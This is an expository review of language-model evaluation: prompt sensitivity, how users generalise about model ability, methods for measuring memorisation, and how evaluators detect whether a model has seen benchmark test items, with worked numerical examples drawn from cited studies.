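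Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without reading a written answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one science benchmark had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Some of the largest effects in older studies may have the same cause. For example, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for a 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

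Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This is plausible for average scores, but less so for individual answers. When people checked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. That is hard to attribute to scoring errors, and it fits with what Faghih and colleagues found.

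Much of the wording an agent receives comes from its harness rather than from the user. The harness is the program that gives the agent its standing instructions and tools, and runs it in a loop until it finishes. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The leaderboard's margins of error covered only variation between repeated runs, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for variation between harnesses, the margins overlapped for every pair.

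### How people decide what to ask

So far, the prompts have come from a population that doesn't depend on the model. In practice, people try a model on a few questions, form an opinion of what else it can do, and choose their next prompts accordingly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the step from observed answers to expectations the human generalisation function. It changes what an evaluator needs to measure:

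- performance on a fixed distribution = Σ p(x) × t(x)
- performance when people choose = Σ h(x | f) × t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if model f answers prompt x correctly and 0 otherwise. The probability p(x) is the same for every model, while h(x | f) is the probability that people will give prompt x to model f.

A model can therefore be better on every question and still have a lower success rate in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler, single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the second see it solve hard problems and assume that it can do all mathematics. If a third of their questions are about single-variable calculus, that model is right only two-thirds of the time.

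Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure how people generalise. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and from 22 harder tasks in BIG-Bench. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would probably change people's minds, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks.

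People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified the first 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggested that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. According to MIT's news article about the research, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were much better at predicting how other people would do on related questions than how models would.

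Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models' actual answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. If b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, a correct answer adds b to the model's total and an incorrect one adds α × (1 − b). The model's score is its total divided by the highest total it could have had. The weight α represents how harmful errors are, and a person with weight α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). When this threshold was 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight, 0.569. When it was 99%, GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, and so do worse where mistakes are very harmful.

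The difference at the 99% threshold is small. α is 99 there, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. On average, they would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. But the score is relative to the maximum possible for each model, so making fewer mistakes does little to raise GPT-4's score. If GPT-4 were wrong on 20% of questions and Alpaca on 60%, misplaced confidence averaged over all questions would be about 12% for GPT-4 and 37% for Alpaca. The experiment therefore suggests that people are slightly more overconfident about each of GPT-4's errors, not that GPT-4 would cause more harm in total. It also used predicted beliefs rather than people's actual decisions to use a model.

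When a better model leads people to try harder prompts, its success rate in use can fall even though its abilities have improved and it hasn't overfitted.

### Counting the user's effort

Success rates also leave out the work of getting a usable answer. Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues, in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, a paper from the 2022 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, propose a framework for models used by ordinary people "in the wild". It compares the cost of doing a task n times with and without the model. Leaving out the weights that put time and quality on one scale, the two costs are:

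- without the model: n × (loss + effort of doing the task)
- with the model: effort of devising a prompt + n × (loss + effort of filling in the prompt, extracting the answer and checking it)

The loss is 0 for a fully useful answer and 1 for a useless one. A person works out the prompt only once, so a model can be worth using for a task that is repeated but not for one that is done once. If a prompt takes 100 seconds to work out, and each use then takes 20 seconds instead of 45, the user recovers the 100 seconds after four uses, provided the answers are equally good.

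Moreno Casares and colleagues asked 36 volunteers to write prompts for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and then rate its answers. Another 34 volunteers did the same tasks without it. The four tasks, each with three versions, were calculating a discount, writing an email to a customer about an investment, suggesting a recipe and writing a children's song. Volunteers using GPT-3 took longer on every task except the song, where the times did not clearly differ. For discounts, the average loss (a measure of error) was 0.61 with GPT-3 and 0.31 without it. For emails, it was 0.59 with GPT-3 and 0.38 without it. Volunteers rated the recipes and songs equally useful with and without GPT-3.

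The results are out of date, but the framework still applies to newer models. A benchmark with carefully written prompts doesn't measure the effort of writing them, and may overstate the quality of the answers that ordinary users get. In this experiment, a third of the email prompts lacked the information GPT-3 needed to do the task.

### Overfitting, ambiguity or a weak prompt?

Suppose a model correctly answers "How many times does 'mango' appear in this list?" but fails when a user types "mangoes in this lot?" The model may have learned to count only when the request resembles those in its training data, which would be a form of overfitting. Or the second prompt may be ambiguous or leave out something the model or the scoring program needs. Different comparisons can help separate these explanations.

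To check whether a prompt is ambiguous, an evaluator can ask several people what it requests. If they disagree, there may be no single correct answer, and the failure is weak evidence about the model. Faghih and colleagues used a similar check on about 1,250 pairs of questions, asking human annotators whether the two wordings in each pair asked the same thing. The annotators agreed with an automatic check on 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark.

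A weak prompt is clear to people but omits useful instructions, such as the labels to choose from or the answer format. If a model fails on one, the evaluator can add the missing instruction and see whether the failure disappears. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) finds that fuller instructions raise accuracy and make it vary less, and that minimal prompts account for a significant part of the sensitivity researchers have measured. On MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and that wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. This analysis left out a fifth wording, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

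Moreno Casares and colleagues suggest varying a task's difficulty to tell whether a model misunderstood the request or lacks the ability to carry it out. If the model succeeds on the easiest versions and fails as they get harder, it probably understood the request but lacks the ability. GPT-3 had an average loss of 0.71 on the easiest discount problem in the researchers' own assessment, which they interpret as a failure to understand the prompt. However, a model with no ability at the task would also fail the easiest problem. Wording the same problem more clearly would help to distinguish the two explanations.

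To test for overfitting to particular wordings, an evaluator needs to compare wordings that were in the training data with equally clear wordings that were not. The questions should be new in both cases, so that the model can't benefit from memorised answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do consistently worse with valid wordings they have not encountered. This is better evidence of overfitting than the general finding that accuracy varies with wording, but unfamiliar wordings may also be harder for other reasons.

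A developer could rule out most of those reasons with a held-out set of wordings. It could write 100 clear ways to request a task, choose 50 at random for post-training, and test the model on new questions using all 100. Because the choice was random, a large difference in performance between the two halves would probably be due to the post-training. Some of the other 50 wordings may have appeared in the web text the model was trained on, which would make the difference smaller.

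Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model, but they can check whether rewording questions turns right answers wrong or wrong answers right. A model that had only memorised benchmark questions should often fail when the wording changes, but should rarely start to succeed. Faghih and colleagues found many changes in both directions, which suggests that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, all 13 models were still 3 to 6 points less accurate on average across the paraphrases. But human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on about 8% of the GSM8K pairs, so paraphrases that changed the question could account for much of that fall.

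## How can memorisation be measured without any benchmark?

Researchers can measure memorisation without a benchmark by taking a passage from the training data and measuring how much of it the model has retained. This doesn't require a question with a known answer, as rewording tests do, and nobody has to specify what the model is for. However, the researchers do need to know at least part of the training data.

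### Continuing a training passage

The simplest test gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) applied this test to passages from the Pile, a public text collection on which several open models were trained. Each model received everything except the last 50 tokens, and a passage counted as extractable if the model's continuation matched those 50 exactly. The share of extractable passages increased with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and of the length of the beginning.

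This test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each passage simply passes or fails. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, object to relying on a single yes-or-no query. The alternative is to calculate the probability of the whole ending:

P(s | p) = Π P(tᵢ | p and the tokens of s before tᵢ), multiplied over all the tokens tᵢ in s

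Suppose an ending has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding will always reproduce the ending, but sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities will do so only about 8% of the time. Now suppose that one of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.45 and a rival token has 0.5. Greedy decoding will no longer reproduce the ending, but random sampling will still do so in 3.6% of attempts. In 50 attempts, the chance of it appearing at least once is 84%.

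In both versions, a model may produce the right ending without having memorised it. Many models can count from 1 to 1,000 whether or not that exact sequence was in their training data. Carlini et al. also tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had not trained on the Pile, and it completed some of the passages. Some of those may have been in GPT-2's own training data, but others were probably easy to predict.

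*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) found that, among passages with few copies in the training data, GPT-Neo models were more likely to reproduce those with a simple structure. Arnold's example of simple text comes from a website's privacy policy, which resembles thousands of others. The test can't distinguish a model that has memorised one policy from a model that has learned how such policies are usually worded.

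### Training with and without the passage

One way to separate the two is to train the model again without the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorisation as the difference this makes:

mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)]

- A is the training procedure, and L measures how accurately the resulting model predicts passage x.
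- S is a random part of the training data that includes x, and S′ is a random part that does not.
- E is the average over many such samples and training runs.

If models predict the passage equally well either way, its counterfactual memorisation is zero.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, argue for a stricter comparison. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of that person's recital depends on memory. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare the model with the best that any amount of training on the other passages could achieve. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the contextual memorisation of passage s after a given epoch is

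(lowest loss without s − current loss with s) / lowest loss without s

or zero if the current loss is not below that lowest loss.

For example, suppose that after five epochs the loss on a passage is 1.2 for a model that trains on it and 1.5 for a twin that doesn't. Dividing the difference by 1.5, as Ghosh and colleagues do, gives a counterfactual memorisation of 20%. But suppose the twin's loss later falls to 1.0 as it learns more of the language from other passages. The first model's 1.2 is no better than the twin can achieve without training on the passage, so its contextual memorisation is zero. If the first model's loss later falls to 0.5, its contextual memorisation rises to 50%.

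The choice of measure can reverse the order in which strings appear to be memorised. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on strings from an artificial language with a known grammar. With a fixed loss threshold, a common string counted as memorised after 6 epochs, a less common one after 10 and a rare one after 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the opposite order. The common string shared most of its patterns with other strings, so a model could predict it well without training on it. Under these two measures, only improvement beyond that level counts as memorisation.

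This doesn't contradict Carlini et al.'s finding that repeating text in the training data increases memorisation. In the artificial language, a string was common because the grammar made it likely, but a paragraph found on a thousand websites may be common only because it was copied. A model that had never seen that paragraph would predict it badly.

### A proverb, and the prior-aware metric

Suppose a model is trained on a novel that contains the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine", and 10,000 other training documents contain the proverb too. The model gives "saves nine" a probability of 0.95 after "a stitch in time", so the novel's sentence easily passes the continuation test. If the developer removed the novel and trained again, the probability would still be about 0.95, so the counterfactual memorisation of that sentence is about zero.

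The model has still memorised the proverb, since general knowledge of English would not be enough to predict "saves nine". If the developer removed all 10,001 copies, the probability might fall to one in a million. The result of a counterfactual test therefore depends on which copies the tester removes. The high probability is good evidence that the model has retained the proverb, but almost none that it learned the proverb from this novel.

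Retraining a large model for every passage would be far too expensive. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only one model. A training passage counts as memorised if it meets two conditions:

- P(s | p) > m, so the model is reasonably likely to produce the ending after its original beginning.
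- P(s | p) / P(s) > n, so the ending is much more likely after that beginning than in general.

They estimate P(s) by averaging the probability of the ending after thousands of other beginnings drawn at random from the training data. In their example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it is a common placeholder name. If the model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.02 there and 0.001 on average elsewhere, the ratio is only 20. If an unusual name also had a probability of 0.02 there but averaged one in ten million elsewhere, the ratio would be 200,000.

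Tiwari and colleagues compared this ratio with counterfactual memorisation for 50 passages, retraining a small GPT-2 model without each one, and found a correlation of 0.71. They then tested Meta's LLaMA and OPT models, where 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would classify as memorised failed the second condition. The highest percentages were for short endings that named people, places or organisations, many of them well known.

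However, the metric would not discount the proverb, because "saves nine" is very unlikely after a random beginning. Its ratio would be enormous even though thousands of sources contain it. The metric filters out endings that are likely after any beginning, but it can't show that a model learned a passage from one source. How much it filters out also depends on n, which Tiwari and colleagues set separately for each model using endings they considered easy to predict.

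### Comparing probabilities with training frequencies

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, look for signs of memorisation across a whole set of texts. They ask whether a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training data. For a phrase a in a question and a related phrase b in its answer, they calculate

P_data(b | a) = (number of times a and b occur in the same document) / (number of times a occurs)

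Distributional memorisation is then the rank correlation between log P_data(b | a) and log P_model(b | a) over all such pairs. It is 1 if the pairs fall in the same order under both probabilities, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models, whose training data they could search. On trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 for three-word phrases. It was weaker on MMLU and not statistically significant for translation or GSM8K's school mathematics problems. This suggests that models rely more on remembered associations for facts than for reasoning. But the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the result is weak evidence about models that are good at mathematics.

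A correlation with training frequencies can also arise without memorisation. People write more often about well-known facts, and a model that had learned what is plausible in the world would also assign those facts higher probabilities.

Memorisation could be measured on any text by comparing a language model's probabilities with those of an "∞-gram" model, which predicts each token from the longest run of preceding text that occurs anywhere in the training data. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses this comparison. Another version of the measure uses pairs of phrases, and needs questions and answers to choose them. Researchers have used both versions on question sets, but the ∞-gram comparison would work without them.

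The measures require very different access:

| Measure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Verbatim continuation | A known training passage and the model's output; token probabilities for the probabilistic version |
| Counterfactual memorisation | The training data and many new training runs |
| Contextual memorisation | The same, plus the loss at each stage of training |
| Distributional memorisation | A searchable copy of the training data, and token probabilities |
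| Prior-aware metric | A known training passage, a random sample of other training text, and token probabilities |

For most commercial models, outsiders can run only the basic continuation test, and only on passages they have good reason to think were in the training data.

### How much can a model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. Their method uses the link between prediction and compression: if a model gives a text probability P, a program can use the model to compress that text to about log₂(1/P) bits. They compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question:

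unintended memorisation of x = log₂(1/P_ref(x)) − log₂(1/max(P_model(x), P_ref(x)))

If the reference model compresses a passage to 200 bits and the tested model compresses it to 170, the tested model has 30 bits of unintended memorisation. If the tested model needs 220 bits, it has none. Any other information the tested model has about the passage counts as generalisation. For example, the training data might include the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A reference model that can do the calculation can easily predict those digits, so a tested model that also predicts them correctly has little or no unintended memorisation.

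Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retains must be memorisation. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

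These models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to larger ones is an extrapolation. If it holds, an eight-billion-parameter model can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained the Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per token. The model would be unable to memorise more than a tiny share of its training text, although it could have memorised some passages completely.

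Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated real text. When the training set was small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the share of passages they could complete fell until it was almost the same as for passages they had never seen. At that point, completing a training passage was no longer evidence that a model had memorised it.

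Loss on new text got worse as the size of the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved once the set exceeded it. This may be because a model without room to store each passage separately has to find patterns that many passages share.

The same experiments were also discouraging for membership inference, which tries to tell whether a passage was in the training data. Morris and colleagues used a common method that classifies a passage as training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. They derived a formula for the method's success from the ratio of model capacity to training-set size, and tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For the largest model, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three training sets, where guessing would score 0.5. The actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

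For a model with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the method does no better than guessing on an average passage. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 had almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. The prediction does not cover passages that appear many times or late in training, which matters when evaluators look for leaked test questions. Sela's probability-based detector had an easier task because it was applied to a small model that had trained on each problem ten times.

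### Monitoring generalisation during training

Developers can save copies of a model during training and look for signs that it is moving from memorisation to generalisation. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) did this with ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Grokking means that a model starts to do well on new examples long after its training loss has stopped improving.

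OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded which experts the model used for each training passage, and calculated two quantities:

- Pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's sequence of experts into another's.
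- Pathway consistency is how smoothly the choice of experts for one passage changes from layer to layer.

They calculated pathway distance and consistency only for passages on which the loss had become low and stayed low. As training continued, the loss on these passages barely changed, but their pathways became more alike and more consistent. Benchmark accuracy rose over the same period. In four subject areas, its correlation with pathway distance was between −0.93 and −0.98, and its correlation with pathway consistency was between 0.92 and 0.99. Its correlation with training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, although one would expect a negative correlation, since accuracy should rise as loss falls.

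The correlations are less impressive than they look, because they come from at most ten versions of one model. Almost any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with steadily rising accuracy. Li and colleagues also needed benchmarks to discover the relationship, and a developer would need them again to check whether it holds for a different model.

Li and colleagues' criterion for memorisation, a low and stable loss, is also weak. OLMoE saw most of its training data only about once, and they acknowledge that its loss on some passages may have been low before it trained on them. Some of the passages counted as memorised may therefore just have been predictable. Tracking pathways takes little compute and could still give a developer early warning that something has changed, but it doesn't measure how well the model generalises.

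### Memorisation advantage in code models

Outsiders who don't know the training data can look for indirect signs of memorisation. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on the assumption that a memorised answer is fragile, so a slight change to the prompt should make performance drop sharply. They define a model's memorisation advantage on a training example with prompt x and answer y as

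|P(y | x) − P(y | x′)|

where x′ is a similar prompt that the model has not seen. In practice, they made a series of increasingly altered prompts by paraphrasing instructions or renaming variables, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one to the next. Their prompts came from 19 benchmarks, so the method avoids the need for training data but not the need for test items.

StarCoder had a score of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. This is plausible evidence of memorisation, since StarCoder's developers had included APPS in its training data. However, they had also included CodeContest, another of these benchmarks, and Djiré and colleagues report an unusually high score only for APPS among the code-writing tasks.

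All the models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns of vulnerability or, less reassuringly, that a model may have seen so many copies of an example that it can handle small changes to it. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model that only half understands a problem may also fail when the wording changes.

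### Why memorisation is not the same as overfitting

A model has to memorise some things to do well on new prompts. If only one training document gives a minor poet's birthplace, a model can't work it out from the others. Suppose 2% of users' questions are about such facts. A model that retained nothing specific to any single document would get nearly all of those questions wrong, which would lower its accuracy on new questions by about 2 percentage points.

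Rare cases can have the same effect when they aren't isolated facts. Arnold cites work by Vitaly Feldman on data with a "long tail" of unusual examples. If a rare type of case occurs only once in the training data, a learner can't tell whether it is a useful example or an error. But rare types together may make up a large share of all cases, so a learner that ignores them all will do worse on new data. By contrast, the spam filter's rule about "Thursday" was harmful because it didn't hold for new emails.

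Ghosh and colleagues found that some memorisation was unavoidable in their experiments. By the time the models reached their lowest average loss on new strings, they had memorised nearly all the training strings in one artificial language and a sizeable share in another. But not all of that memorisation was useful. When the researchers temporarily removed the strings with the lowest loss from training, the models memorised less and did as well or better on new strings.

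Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, show that excessive memorisation can also be hard to see in a test score. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and compared the versions after 3 and 10 epochs:

| | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K test problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
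| The same problems with a harmless opening phrase added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average of six other benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |

After 10 epochs, accuracy on GSM8K had hardly changed, but perplexity on its reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the later model assigned much lower probabilities to the reference solutions. It could still reach the right answer with a different solution, since a mathematics problem often has several valid ones. Its answers were also less varied, so making several attempts at a problem helped less.

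The model had clearly overfitted as measured by log loss, but not as measured by accuracy on similar problems. Phrases such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together" lowered the later model's score by 4 points on average and the earlier model's by 1.5, which suggests that the later model had become more dependent on the form of its training prompts.

The fall on other benchmarks is weaker evidence. Almost half of it comes from multiple-choice science questions on which both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. They may often have failed to answer in the right format. Without those questions, the average fall is 1.2 points. Averaging the changes that training had made to the two versions produced a better model than either, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the other benchmarks.

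### What a user can learn about a new prompt

The number of novels a model can recite is little help in predicting how well it will summarise a newly written contract, which was never in its training data. Even when a model has memorised the answer to a question, that answer may be wrong or out of date.

A model's ability to recite text can also change separately from its ability to do tasks. In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) added a layer to two open models. The layer discards some information just before the model predicts each token. The models became much less likely to reproduce passages from four well-known books, while their benchmark results remained competitive.

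A low memorisation score doesn't rule out overfitting either. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of contracts that the party named first is usually the seller, and relies on this even when the contract says otherwise. Removing any one of those contracts from the training data would make almost no difference, so a counterfactual test would find no memorisation. The model would still misidentify the seller in any new contract that named the buyer first.

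## Can an evaluator find out whether a model has seen the test?

An evaluator can sometimes show that a model has seen a test, but can almost never show that it hasn't. The strength of the evidence depends on the evaluator's access. A developer can search the training data for test items, someone with a copy of the model can examine the probabilities it assigns to them, and a customer of a closed model usually sees only its replies. Every method can flag an item that the model never saw (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that it did see (a miss).

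### Searching the training data

In the most common search, the developer lists every run of n consecutive words, called an n-gram, in each test item and flags the item if too many of its n-grams also occur in the training data. According to Arena, which runs a public ranking of chatbots, the developers of GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2 all used this method.

False alarms occur when a test shares text with documents that don't contain its questions. If a reading test quotes an encyclopaedia article, the article will match even when the question and its answer appear nowhere in the training data. Misses are just as easy to produce. A 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words, and replacing only the 7th and 14th words changes all of them, so a search for eight-word matches would miss the question.

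Embedding search is meant to catch reworded copies. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The developer then flags training texts whose lists are close to a test item's. The cutoff is hard to set because a loose one flags questions that merely share a topic, while a strict one misses paraphrases. Arena found that paraphrased or translated test items could get past both kinds of search, so neither reliably filters out semantic duplicates, which are texts that explain in different words how to solve a test item.

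In 2026, a leak of reworded test questions went unnoticed until outsiders read the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model that a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. One of its data sources was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels its only file "train" by default. The program that assembled the data relied on that label, so it included GPQA's test questions, and paraphrases of them ended up in the training data in English and machine-translated German.

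The team had tracked benchmark scores during training and seen nothing odd. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the later part of training. Over the same period, it also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and by 9 points on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU. Some of the GPQA rise was probably ordinary progress too, but nobody can say how much without a version of Soofi S trained on clean data.

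Droste and colleagues confirmed the leak, withdrew the GPQA scores, and found that the same mistake had let in three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model. They now check every data source against a list of approved files, which addresses the cause. They also screen the training data for n-grams from their tests, though this screen might well have missed the leaked questions, because they were paraphrases. The decision to publish the data exposed the leak.

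Outsiders who lack the training data sometimes search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked up 513 MMLU questions and read the top five search results for each. They flagged a question if the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. This measures how public the questions are. A model may not have seen a flagged question, because the page may have gone online after the training cutoff or been filtered out by the developer. It may also have seen questions that weren't flagged, since five search results are a tiny part of its training data. The paper also estimates that contamination added about 4 points to accuracy, but it calculated this figure by multiplying the accuracy by the flagged share and a constant of 0.4, rather than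 by measuring the effect.

### Reading the model's probabilities

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can compute the model's loss on each test item, but a low loss may mean either that the model memorised the item or that the item is predictable. Min-K%, a widely used detector, tries to separate the two cases by averaging the loss over only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Suppose two ten-token passages each have a total loss of 18 bits. In the first, eight tokens have a loss of 0.5 bits each and the other two have a loss of 7 bits each. In the second, every token has a loss of 1.8 bits. The average losses are equal, but with k set to 20, the Min-K% values are 7 bits and 1.8 bits. New text usually contains a few tokens that are hard to predict, such as a name or a number. A passage without any is more likely to have been in the training data, so Min-K%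 flags passages with low values. Formulaic text also has few such tokens, even when it is new, so it causes false positives. The method also tends to miss passages that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens.

Min-K% did little better than guessing in a recent comparison. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) used 11 base models with known training data to test how well each method could separate datasets the models had trained on from datasets newer than the models. Methods were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset looks more contaminated than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Plain loss scored 0.585 and Min-K% 0.599. Adjusting the loss for how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the text raised the score to 0.759, which suggests that simple text had caused some of the errors.

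A developer that can retrain its model has another way to tell easy items from memorised ones. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) train several copies of a model on the same data in different orders. Many training examples support the answer to an easy question, so the order hardly matters and the copies agree. A memorised answer depends on when the model saw that one item, so the copies' confidence varies more. If the probability of the correct answer has a standard deviation of σ across the copies, the method multiplies a confident model's probability by 1 − 2σ. With σ = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.54. Sun, Zhan and Gales developed the method on models with three billion parameters, and training a much larger model several times would be expensive.

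The order of the questions can also reveal whether a model has seen the test. Benchmarks are usually published as a file, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to the whole benchmark in its published order, then does the same for many random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model never saw it, it is equally likely to take any rank among the random ones, so it has only a 1% chance of ranking above all of 99 shuffles.

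Easy questions don't cause false alarms in this test, because they are just as easy in any order. But a file sorted by topic or difficulty can cause them, because each question then helps to predict the next. The test misses leaks if the developer shuffled the questions, or if the questions reached the training data one at a time from different web pages.

A newer method is to put other items from the same dataset in front of a test item and measure how the model's confidence changes. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) reports that these examples usually make a model more confident about a dataset it hasn't seen, because they show it the topic and format. If the dataset was in the training data, the examples may lower the model's confidence, apparently by disrupting what it has memorised, so a fall in confidence is treated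 as a sign of contamination. In the comparison by Lau and colleagues, this method had an AUC of 0.961, far above the methods based on loss alone.

### Working from outputs alone

When a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, evaluators have to rely on what the model writes. An older test gives the model the first half of a benchmark question and treats an exact or near-exact completion as a sign that the model has seen the question before. As with the passages in the Pile, a model can sometimes complete text it has never seen, and here the evaluator has supplied half of it. The test can also miss a model that has learned the answer to a question but can't repeat the question's wording.

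Hiding smaller pieces makes false alarms more likely. Reddy and Karmakar hid either one wrong option or one long word in each of their 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to restore it. They flagged a question if the model got the word exactly right or matched at least half of the option's wording. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions, more than five times the rate from their web search, and they interpret this as evidence that the models had memorised most of the questions.

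This is weak evidence, because the missing text can often be guessed from context. Anyone who reads "The heart pumps ____ around the body" can supply the missing word, and if three options are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is easy to guess. Picking at random from the whole vocabulary would almost never give the right word, so a fair comparison would instead apply the same test to new questions of the same kind. DeepSeek-R1 restored none of the 513 words, while the other models restored at least half of theirs. The paper attributes this to an unusual form of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read DeepSeek-R1's answers, since the model also scored only 29% on a sample of ordinary MMLU questions.

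Lau and colleagues adapt the approach of Zawalski and colleagues for models that return only text. At a chosen position in a document, they ask the model for the next token twice, once with excerpts from three similar documents in front and once without. They then record whether the excerpts turned a wrong prediction into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. The contamination score is the share of the changed predictions that got worse:

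score = number made worse / (number made worse + number corrected)

For one patent in Pythia-410M's training data, the excerpts made 11 predictions worse and corrected 2, giving a score of 0.85. For a patent from 2025, they made 1 prediction worse and corrected 10, giving a score of 0.09.

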